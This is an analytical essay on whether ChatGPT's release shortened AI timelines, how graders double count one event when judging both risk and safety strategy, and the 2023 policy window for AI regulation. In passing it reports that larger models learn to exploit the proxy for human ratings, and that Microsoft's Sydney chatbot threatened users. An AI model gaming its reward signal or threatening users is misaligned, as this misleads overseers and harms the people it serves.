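# When one event changes both the estimate of AI risk and the verdict on AI safety strategy

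## Two uses of one event, and how they become circular

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, called it an early demo, according to The Decoder's article *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI's launch announcement presented ChatGPT as the latest step in "iterative deployment", the company's policy of releasing a series of AI systems and using the lessons from each to make later ones safer.

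People from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, helped to produce ChatGPT. OpenAI had voiced concern about safety since its founding in 2015, and safety researchers there had developed one of the methods behind ChatGPT. After its release, many people in the field expected powerful AI sooner than before, and governments started to pay attention to the danger. So ChatGPT became evidence in disputes about both how great the risk from AI is and whether the strategies that had led to ChatGPT were wise.

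The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) set out the complaint against OpenAI in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. It holds that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because every advance brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt. Alexander replied that a company with that aim would wait after each release until society had caught up, whereas OpenAI had helped Microsoft launch another chatbot, Bing, within three months.

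Andrew Critch, who has helped found several organisations that work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), took the opposite view. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch (2023) judged that OpenAI had reduced the risk on balance, mainly because its products were useful enough and fallible enough for the public to discuss AI in concrete terms. One reader agreed, and called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to discussion of AI risk since the blog essays that had started much of it in the late 2000s. Another reader accepted that ChatGPT had raised awareness but thought its overall effect was harmful, because the release had also drawn hype and venture capital, and most of that money went into making AI more capable.

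### The terms of the dispute

In this report, a *grader* is anyone who judges, after the fact, whether a safety strategy was good. Alexander and Critch are graders, and so is a civil servant judging whether OpenAI's early releases did any good.

A grader works from a *risk model*, a set of beliefs about how likely an AI catastrophe is, when it could come and what would cause or prevent it. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20%, and below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. He thought a gradual loss of control over the world economy was more likely to lead to extinction than a takeover by a single machine. A risk model also includes *timelines*, which are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. In 2022, for example, Metaculus forecasters gave 2040 as the date for human-like AI. Timelines "shorten"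 when the expected date moves closer.

A *verdict* is a grader's judgement that a strategy helped or harmed, compared with what would have happened without it, such as "OpenAI's releases reduced the risk". This comparison is hard because nobody observes the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had a decision been different. Some graders have guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, a rival would have released something similar within months, while others have guessed it would have taken years.

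Critch thought extinction more likely than survival, but he was still, on balance, a fan of OpenAI. He also raised his estimate of the chance of extinction by a single out-of-control AI from 10–15% to 15–25% after watching Microsoft's behaviour, which he considered reckless enough to justify sanctions. A reader objected that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had made it a partner, and that this was fairly predictable. If the reader is right, OpenAI is responsible for some of the danger that Critch attributed to Microsoft, and his favourable verdict on OpenAI depends partly on how he divided responsibility between the two companies.

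*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A rater might compare two replies to a question about headaches and prefer the accurate one to the one with an invented dose. After many such ratings, the model produces more replies like the preferred ones. OpenAI said RLHF substantially reduced ChatGPT's harmful and untruthful output. RLHF was also a safety strategy, and graders disagree about it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on the method between 2017 and 2020, wrote that he still stood behind those reasons, and answered critics who thought the research had done more harm than good. They mainly argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so hastens the arrival of dangerous systems.

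### Good bets that lose

Suppose a friend offers Anna a bet on one toss of a fair coin. The friend pays her £30 if it lands heads, and she pays the friend £10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth £10 to her on average (half of £30 minus half of £10), and she can afford to lose, so she accepts. The coin lands tails.

An *ex ante verdict* judges a decision using only what could be known when the person made it. Anna chose well by that standard. An *ex post verdict* judges the decision's effects using everything known now, and by that standard the bet cost her £10. Both verdicts are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she was foolish to bet because she lost. Psychologists call this mistake outcome bias. She would also be wrong to conclude from a single tails that her friend had bent the coin.

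Much of the argument over ChatGPT mixes ex post and ex ante verdicts. One critic of the release conceded that OpenAI had not realised how much hype and investment would follow. An ex post verdict includes all of that investment anyway, while an ex ante verdict can include only what the company should have foreseen. The critic in effect also made an ex ante charge, by blaming the liberal publishing culture that had produced the surprise.

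The same discipline applies to giving OpenAI credit. A sceptic in another discussion asked whether anyone at OpenAI had named public alarm as a reason for its release schedule, or whether admirers had supplied the reason afterwards. Someone replied with a passage from OpenAI, which Alexander also quotes, about giving policymakers time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. OpenAI published that passage early in 2023, after public attention had begun to grow, so it is weak evidence of what the company intended in November 2022, although it fits with the talk of iterative deployment in the launch announcement. The ex post verdict is unaffected, because if public attention reduced the risk, it did so whether or not anyone planned it.

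### The loop

A grader who uses one event both to revise a risk model and to judge a strategy can end up reasoning in a circle. It takes four steps:

1. A strategy contributes to an event. Safety researchers develop RLHF, OpenAI adopts a policy of early release, and ChatGPT appears.
2. The event changes the grader's risk model. The grader tries ChatGPT and now expects human-level AI much sooner.
3. The grader scores the strategy with the changed model. With fewer years left, any loss of time looks more serious, and the score falls.
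4. The grader cites the score as support for the model. Even the work of people who cared about safety turned out to be harmful, the grader reasons, so the situation must be as dire as the model implies.

The first step is a causal claim, which is not circular but can be false. One critic told Christiano that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was conversational, aimed at ordinary users, and easy to access, and that people had not noticed how good language models had already become. He also thought that training on examples of good dialogue without RLHF would have had a very similar effect. If he is right, ChatGPT's consequences are weak evidence about whether RLHF research was good or bad, and judging the research by them is a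 mistake even before the reasoning becomes circular.

Changing a risk model after an event is ordinary learning. The size of the change should depend on what the grader knew beforehand. A person who had used GPT-3 for two years had less to learn from ChatGPT than a minister who had never heard of GPT-3.

Scoring the strategy with the changed model is also sound, provided that the verdict is ex post. Take a grader who thought superintelligence was twenty years away and now thinks it is eight, as in the Metaculus figures. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the twelve missing years had never been there, because AI was advancing faster than the grader knew, and that the release itself removed the other two. Those two years were a tenth of the time available on the old model, but a fifth of the ten years available on the new one. The grader can therefore judge the release to be twice as harmful,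 relative to the time available, as it would have looked before. But it would be wrong to blame OpenAI for all twelve years, since ten of them only correct the grader's earlier estimate. Blaming OpenAI for not knowing in 2022 what ChatGPT made plain in 2023 would also be wrong, because it presents an ex post verdict as an ex ante one.

The reasoning becomes circular when the grader cites the score as support for the risk model. In the example, the loss of a fifth is so large only because the timeline has already shortened. Using that loss to argue that the timeline should shorten further is *double counting*, because it updates a belief twice on one observation, as if there were two independent observations. A grader may find new evidence while working out the score, such as a document showing how close a rival was to releasing its own chatbot. That document can properly change the risk model,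 but the score adds no further evidence.

Circular reasoning can just as easily favour optimism. In one discussion an OpenAI employee, who disclosed the connection, argued that people take AI risk seriously roughly in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI, so the wave of interest in regulation was probably not feasible before ChatGPT. He concluded that pessimists had been far too gloomy about governments and should consider whether their probability of catastrophe was too high. He also concluded that the safety community, himself included, had been too pessimistic about OpenAI's gradual releases. He therefore used the same few months of news both to revise the risk model and to judge a strategy. This is legitimate so far, because each conclusion rests on the news and neither depends on the other. It would become circular if the apparent success of the release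 strategy were then used as a further reason to think the risk low. One commenter also questioned whether the results were known yet, since governments might still intervene in ways that made matters much worse.

### What people reported after 2023

A forum thread looking back on 2023 asked participants how the year had changed their views on timelines, risks and plans. One respondent's probability of doom, meaning their estimate of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe, had fallen because the range of ideas acceptable in mainstream debate had widened dramatically. It fell only moderately because timelines had also shortened. The respondent had become far more optimistic about policy and, because of ChatGPT, much more optimistic that RLHF could make an AI behave reasonably in ordinary situations. They had also become more worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks and had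 lost some confidence in Altman's leadership of OpenAI.

The respondent carefully counted public attention and lost time once each, since they move the estimate in opposite directions. The respondent also did not treat the improved outlook as a point in favor of the people who had released the product.

Another respondent lowered his estimate from around 30% to around 25% because governments had begun to take AI seriously in a way he had not predicted. His timelines had not changed. He also credited GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, so it was unclear which event had caught governments' attention. A follow-up comment tempered the optimism about RLHF with a former DeepMind employee's account of how larger models learn to exploit the proxy for human ratings. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new ratings, and the finished product's good behaviour had hidden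 that labour.

A handful of volunteers describing their own changes of mind cannot show how common any of these reactions was, but their accounts do show how a grader can separate the parts. In *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, another writer reached no verdict. OpenAI's plan to release early, so that the world has longer to take AI seriously, now seemed "less crazy" to this writer, who had found the public more receptive than expected. But the writer did not know whether an equivalent release some years later, with more computing power available, would have left the world in more or less danger, and so recommended no release schedule.

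That restraint is justified, because a fall in someone's probability of doom doesn't necessarily mean that the risk itself fell. A clear blood test gives a patient good reason to feel safer, but it doesn't improve their health. Similarly, a grader who learns from ChatGPT that governments will respond to visible AI progress may rightly lower their estimate of the risk. But some of that willingness may have existed before the release, which would then have revealed it rather than created it. The difference between the grader's estimates before and after November 2022 measures a change in belief, so reaching a verdict requires comparing the world with the release to the world without it.

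So we need to find out three things about ChatGPT, or any other event that graders use in this way: what it revealed about the world as it already was, what it caused that would otherwise have happened later or not at all, and whether the grader counted it more than once.

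## Did ChatGPT's release reveal short timelines or cause them?

Someone who said in 2023 that ChatGPT had shortened timelines could have meant that it had revealed how far AI had already come, or that its release had sped up AI development. The Metaculus forecasters who moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 did not have to specify which they meant, so the new date does not distinguish between the two.

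The *learned shift* is the part of a change in forecasts that comes from discovering how the world already was. The *caused shift* is the part that comes from the event itself speeding up or slowing down AI development. Together they make up the whole change:

change in forecast = learned shift + caused shift

Dividing a change in a forecast into what was learned and what was caused takes three dates. Let B be the forecast before the event and A the forecast after it. Let N be the date the same forecaster would give if she knew everything the event had revealed, but the event had not sped anything up. The learned shift is B − N, the caused shift is N − A, and they add up to B − A whatever N is. In the earlier example, the forecast moved twelve years closer and ten of those years were learned, so N is 2033. Anyone can look up B and A online, but N is a guess because nobody can observe a world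 where the event sped nothing up. Most of the argument over how much time was lost to ChatGPT's release is therefore about N.

A verdict on a safety strategy should count only the shortening of timelines that the strategy caused. The years that people learned they didn't have would be missing with or without the strategy. A homeowner might expect her roof to last twenty more years and learn from a surveyor that it will last eight. If the surveyor cracked some tiles and took a month off the roof's life, she can ask him to pay for that month, but not for the twelve years.

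The two parts are easy to confuse because one person's discovery can move everyone's date. A Google executive who learns from ChatGPT that the public wants chatbots may hire another thousand engineers. The public already wanted them, but the engineers' work brings advanced AI closer, so its effect belongs to the caused shift. An unchanged forecast also doesn't show that a strategy did no harm. Someone who had expected a chatbot boom since 2020 had no reason to move their date when it came, but the boom could still have made advanced AI arrive sooner.

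### How far the forecasts moved

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander presented the critics' case as though ChatGPT's release had shortened timelines by the full twelve years. If the forecasters had overreacted, as he suspected, some of those years were their own mistake, and it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for them.

Metaculus's neighbouring questions also give reason to doubt that ChatGPT did most of the moving. One asks when a weakly general AI will appear. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, that means a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, with tests such as solving the maths section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Another question asks about general AI and sets harder tests. The forecasts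 ran as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | a little over two years away | about ten years away |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The October 2022 figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which presents them alongside the results of a forecasting tournament that closed the same day, a month before ChatGPT came out. The March 2023 row comes from the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and the February 2025 row comes from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The July 2026 dates come from Metaculus's own list of questions.

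Before ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for weakly general AI had already fallen by about fourteen years. It fell by about three more in the months after, but by July 2026 it had returned to 2028, where it had been before the release. One Metaculus forecaster said he moved from 2034 to 2026 after the news of Gato, a single system that both played games and handled language, because his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine the two. So part of the fall reflected the question's specific requirements, and part of the later rise may too.

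The general AI date, by contrast, fell by about seven years between October 2022 and March 2023 and has stayed close to its new level since. Anthony (2020) set that question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in late October 2025 the forecast was June 2033, with a range from 2028 to 2045. With a range that wide, a change of a few months means little. The seven-year drop is more plausibly an effect of ChatGPT, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether the forecasters had learned something or expected AI to speed up.

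Readers of the March 2023 post plotted the general AI forecasts and found that the predicted dates moved later through 2021, then sharply earlier from around the start of 2022. One reader fitted a straight line, found the date approaching by 5.5 years per calendar year, and extrapolated to general AI in October 2025. Another used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards and got October 31, 2023. Both dates have passed, and forecasters still expect general AI in 2032. The lines tracked how fast people were revising their forecasts, which can happen much faster than progress in AI.

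Alexander's two dates are also rough. He quoted 2031 for superintelligence, which is a year or two earlier than the date Metaculus forecasters gave that same spring for general AI, a lower bar. A reader of the March post complained that the site's forecasts were inconsistent. For superintelligence, Metaculus asks how many months after weakly general AI it will arrive. In February 2025 the median forecast was 42.2 months. Adding that to October 2027 gives spring 2031 again, though medians from separate questions do not strictly add. If forecasters have kept the same gap since, the date they gave in July 2026 implies early 2032 for superintelligence. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander later gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

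AI researchers' forecasts moved just as sharply. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The previous survey, in 2022, had given 2060, and between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only a year. According to AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, researchers answered in October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 round. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, but so did GPT-4, Bing's chatbot, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

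Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the newest survey round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The date had moved again, to 2042. But the 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from.

These dates depend heavily on how the surveyors ask. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, and got 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The newest round got 2098. On the tasks question, respondents who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 in the 2022 survey, so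 the researchers did change their minds, but the thirteen years are not a precise measure of how much.

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks that had appeared in 2022. Their dates moved one year earlier on average, though eleven moved later, while the date for AI being able to do everything moved thirteen years earlier. The two shifts should have been about equal if the researchers had thought that ChatGPT brought all of AI forward by a fixed amount. Some respondents may have expected a lasting rise in the speed of progress, which would move distant dates further than near ones. I would guess that more of them had changed their minds about how far existing methods could go, which is learned shift, but the survey results aren't enough to confirm this.

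### The cost of ChatGPT in weeks

Estimating directly how much ChatGPT's release shortened timelines requires a mechanism, and the usual one is that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI research, which brought advanced AI closer. In January 2023 Christiano argued over the size of this effect with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in the comments under Christiano's defence of RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

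Christiano thought Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit for the growth in AI investment. OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) had also affected investment, among other things. If each of them got credit on the same scale as ChatGPT, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

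Habryka answered by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that market conditions and successful products could move it by about 50% from year to year, and thought half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on products. $10 billion is 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and was happy to agree to an increase of 2–5% on a total that large.

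One participant then defended Habryka by pointing out a flaw in the adding-up argument. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects do not add up to the size of the total effect. Suppose a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by about $10 billion. The total variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, so the standard deviation is $100 billion, while the sizes of the hundred separate effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times as much. Another participant gave a simpler case. If two founders start a company and neither would have done it alone, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, and the two impacts add up to twice that. So the sum of the claims about ChatGPT, GPT-3 and Google can exceed 100% without any of them being false. Christiano's objection still works as a check on scale, and it led Habryka to state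 what total he had in mind.

The two men then estimated how much sooner the extra money would bring human-level AI. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. He expected companies to aim the extra money at human-level AI more directly than most AI spending, which made it perhaps three to five times as harmful per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives only three to ten weeks, but Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and for the extra money attracting further investment. He added that he worried more about the number of companies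 joining the race than about the lost weeks.

### Would somebody else have done it?

An extra $10 billion in 2023 shortens timelines by much less if most of the money would have arrived in 2024 anyway. People in AI safety call this replaceability, and Christiano considered it a huge correction to Habryka's figure. He argued that people would eventually have noticed how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by three and a half months. He thought the sensible question was how much money had arrived early, and how early.

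Habryka thought ChatGPT was far from inevitable. He wrote that nobody had built it in the year and a half since GPT-3, though the gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case. He added that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he did not count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved its models a good deal in that time, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He believed that a team under the OpenAI researcher John Schulman had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety research. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman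 wanted to make useful things.

Habryka said he would give more weight to RLHF teams in organisations with no ties to Christiano or his colleagues. That is the right kind of evidence if it dates from before December 2022, because any company that adopted RLHF later may have been copying ChatGPT.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

RLHF's share of the blame also depends on what OpenAI would have used in its place. The obvious substitute was supervised training on examples of good answers. Christiano argued that this would have worked nearly as well, citing two models that OpenAI had already offered to developers: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them.

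Other people in the thread who had tried the models disagreed about them. One had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in test conversations, then tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly found it better at dialogue. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. Comparing the two older models also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of human ratings, because ratings went into both. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. One participant also wondered whether the models' underlying training data differed.

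Habryka argued that RLHF's advantage was instead the finer control it gives developers, including over controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Someone else suggested that the two methods might produce equally good answers at their best but differ in how well they prevent bad ones. Companies care a great deal about bad answers when deciding whether to launch a product, so RLHF could have been important to ChatGPT even if it barely changed benchmark scores.

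Then, in February 2023, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened some of its users. Habryka returned to the thread and said this looked like new evidence. Based on guesses by the writer Gwern, he thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best technology after RLHF and that the result was "economically unviable". If he was right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

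However, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. It searched the web, and users were deliberately planting text for it to find. It also repeated itself a lot, which one participant took as a sign that Microsoft had trained it badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor an early version of Google's LaMDA had this problem, although they were also trained without RLHF. Alexander suggested, in what he called total guesswork, that Microsoft had received a rough draft of GPT-4 and skipped the steps OpenAI would have taken to finish it. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

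Sydney makes it only somewhat more likely that RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success, because outsiders knew so little about how Microsoft had trained it. It doesn't support Habryka's other claim, that nobody else would have developed RLHF soon, because a company whose chatbot has just threatened customers has a strong reason to look for a better way to train it.

A verdict on RLHF research should count only the part of ChatGPT's harm that RLHF contributed. Habryka's figures put that part at half or more of 8 to 16 weeks, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this might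 place him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

### Why other estimates run to months and years

Some critics estimate much larger losses by imagining larger changes to history. In a 2023 discussion about whether a careful AI company can reduce risk, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months over the previous nine months. The critic reasoned that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

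Someone on the other side of that discussion thought it was a big leap from releasing a product some months early to reaching transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) the same number of months early. The most important companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable if ChatGPT had come out later. The critic replied that early releases compound by bringing in talent and investment sooner, so the gap between products was if anything a minimum for the time lost. But investors and engineers were going to arrive before transformative AI anyway. If every step happens three months sooner, transformative AI also arrives three months sooner. The loss would be larger only if the early release also sped up later progress, and the critic didn't estimate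 by how much.

The largest figure comes from a reader of Critch's essay, who estimated that something like ChatGPT would have been built three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and had not invested in RLHF. The reader thought that few organisations were in a position to try either, and that fewer would have done so. The reader said they were eyeballing the number and asked for better estimates.

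Three to seven years without chatbots need not mean three to seven more years before human-level AI. The reader described two extreme cases. In one, human-level AI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough, and OpenAI's early models cost no time at all. In the other, AI advances through a series of discoveries, and making one of them early brings the end closer. The reader thought that the real world was nearer to the second case and so counted most of the delay as lost time. (Others replied that alignment researchers could not have made much use of those years without language models to study.)

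Set against the twelve years between 2043 and 2031, the estimates look like this:

| Who made the estimate | What would have been different | Time lost | Compared with 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | no release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–0.6% |
| Habryka | no ChatGPT, and none of the investment and racing it set off | 8–16 weeks | 1.3–2.6% |
| Critic of careful AI companies | no Anthropic | 3–5 months | 2.1–3.5% |
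| Reader of Critch's essay | no OpenAI bets on scaling or RLHF | 3–7 years | 25–58% |

A person could accept both the top row and the bottom row, because OpenAI would still have had GPT-3, its trained staff and a nearly finished GPT-4 if it had not released ChatGPT, but would have had none of them if it had not bet on scaling. The right estimate therefore depends on which decision is being judged. Someone judging OpenAI's policy of early release needs an estimate like Christiano's or Habryka's. Someone judging whether OpenAI should have scaled up language models at all needs one like the last, which mostly measures decisions from 2019 and 2020 and should not be used to condemn the release of a chatbot in 2022.

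The percentages in the last row can also mislead. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the forecasters who said 2043 in 2022 had already seen it, and their forecast already largely reflected any time lost to OpenAI's building it. The three to seven years therefore can't be counted as a quarter or a half of the twelve-year change. The two figures are only comparable in size. ChatGPT's release, however, fell between the two forecasts. If it shortened timelines by one to sixteen weeks, more than 97% of the twelve-year change had some other source, such as learning, over-reaction or other companies' progress. All of these estimates are guesses, but Habryka's would have to be too low by a factor of nearly twenty for the release to account for half of the change.

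### What would private access have taught?

A thought experiment can help find N, the date with the learning but without the speeding up. Imagine that OpenAI invites a forecaster to its office in October 2022 and lets her use the model behind ChatGPT for a week. She promises to tell nobody, and OpenAI never releases the model. Any revision to her forecast is then entirely learned shift, because her use of the model attracts no investors and alarms no rivals. Suppose she moves her forecast from 2043 to 2032, while similar forecasters who saw the public release move theirs from 2043 to 2031. N is then 2032, and the caused shift is one year.

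Even that year probably overstates what the release caused. The public release also showed how investors, rivals and ordinary users would react to a good chatbot, and some of this was news about the world as it already was. If Google answers within months, for example, a forecaster learns that Google had been closer to a chatbot of its own than she thought. She could not have learned that from a private session, so its effect on her forecast is counted in the remaining year, even though the release did not cause Google's earlier progress.

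Something close to this experiment had already happened in public. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, and OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model closely related to ChatGPT, a few days before ChatGPT itself. One forum contributor who knew the earlier models reported that ChatGPT had barely changed their timeline, though it made short timelines feel a lot more real. Another remarked that GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did if the user was willing to wrestle with it. People like these had done most of their learning before the release. If they still changed their timelines a lot in December 2022, they must either have expected the release to speed up AI or have been catching up on evidence they had neglected.

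Most people had never used GPT-3, and they had less reason to trust what they heard about it. A commenter under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* disagreed that everyone should have updated years earlier, when insiders did. He wrote that before the public could try the models, news about human-level AI had the same breathless tone as crypto scams, and only direct access could show that GPT-4 worked where IBM's much-advertised Watson had not. He had a point, because somebody who first used a language model in December 2022 could reasonably move their forecast by a decade in an afternoon. That decade would still be learned shift, even though it took a public release to teach them. Metaculus forecasters had been paying closer attention, which may be why they had moved their date for weakly general AI fourteen years earlier before ChatGPT's release.

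## Whether a strategy earns credit for the policy window it opened

Critics of ChatGPT's release mainly object to the time lost. Its defenders point out that less than a year later, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. A *policy window* is a limited period in which governments are unusually ready to act on an issue. If ChatGPT opened one, a grader has to decide how much credit OpenAI deserves for what governments then did, and whether that makes up for the lost time.

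### How a policy window opens

The idea comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises his theory, the multiple streams framework. Kingdon thought that people often have a solution in hand before the government notices a problem. These people, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, may work inside or outside government, and they wait for a problem that their preferred solution might fit. They may have come across the solution by accident or adopted it to help their careers.

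Politicians are open to this because they are short of time and often don't know what policy they want until late in the process. More information doesn't always help them, since one event can be interpreted in several ways. Herweg and colleagues note that a government could treat COVID-19 as a question of public health, civil rights, economics or globalisation. A minister could likewise see ChatGPT as a way for pupils to cheat, a threat to office jobs, a chance for national industry, or an early sign of machines that might escape human control.

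According to Kingdon, three streams have to meet before an issue gets onto the agenda:

- The problem stream contains conditions that people might come to see as problems. A worsening statistic, a failing programme or a "focusing event" such as a serious accident can draw attention to one, but somebody still has to persuade politicians that it is a problem.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out. A proposal has better prospects if it is feasible, affordable, acceptable to other specialists and likely to win a majority.
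- The politics stream contains governments, parliaments, parties, interest groups and the national mood, which is public opinion as politicians perceive it.

A window opens when a problem becomes pressing, or when the government or the national mood changes. A new proposal can't open one by itself. While the window is open, a policy entrepreneur can attach a proposal to the problem, but an elected official also has to take it up and look for a majority.

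On this account, ChatGPT could supply a problem and change the public mood, but the proposals and the politicians had to come from elsewhere. What governments did in 2023 therefore had several causes, and OpenAI's release was at most one of them.

### The window of 2023

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh applied Kingdon's framework to generative AI in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024) and treated ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event. They argued that the launch further concentrated power in the large technology companies, which were using their technology and political influence to become key actors in policymaking. A policy window helps whoever is ready to use it, so a grader can't assume that everything that followed the launch reduced the risk.

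AI safety advocates made their first large public appeal in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter (reposted in Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*). The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

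The letter's signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, people argued about the policy window. Some worried that the letter was too early and would look like crying wolf. Another thought that a much better letter two months later would do less good, because the shock of GPT-4 would have faded. Somebody asked why there was no better-prepared proposal, given that people in AI governance had long expected such a moment. The answer was that several topics in the field each depended on one or two extremely busy people. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream held few ready proposals when the window opened,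 and ChatGPT's early arrival had given specialists less time to prepare them.

The second attempt contained no proposals. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence urging the world to treat the possibility that AI wipes out humanity as seriously as it treats pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. More than 350 people signed, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

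Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, observed that the new statement was hardly more detailed but did not call for a pause. He suspected that company leaders liked it because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said instead that the statement was short because people might object to small details in a longer text, and its main message could get lost.

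The business news site Verdict (2023) described a hasty reversal by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who had welcomed AI development. By then he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the G7 governments had discussed AI, and the extinction statement had been published. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, likewise found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a belief that AI threatened humanity.

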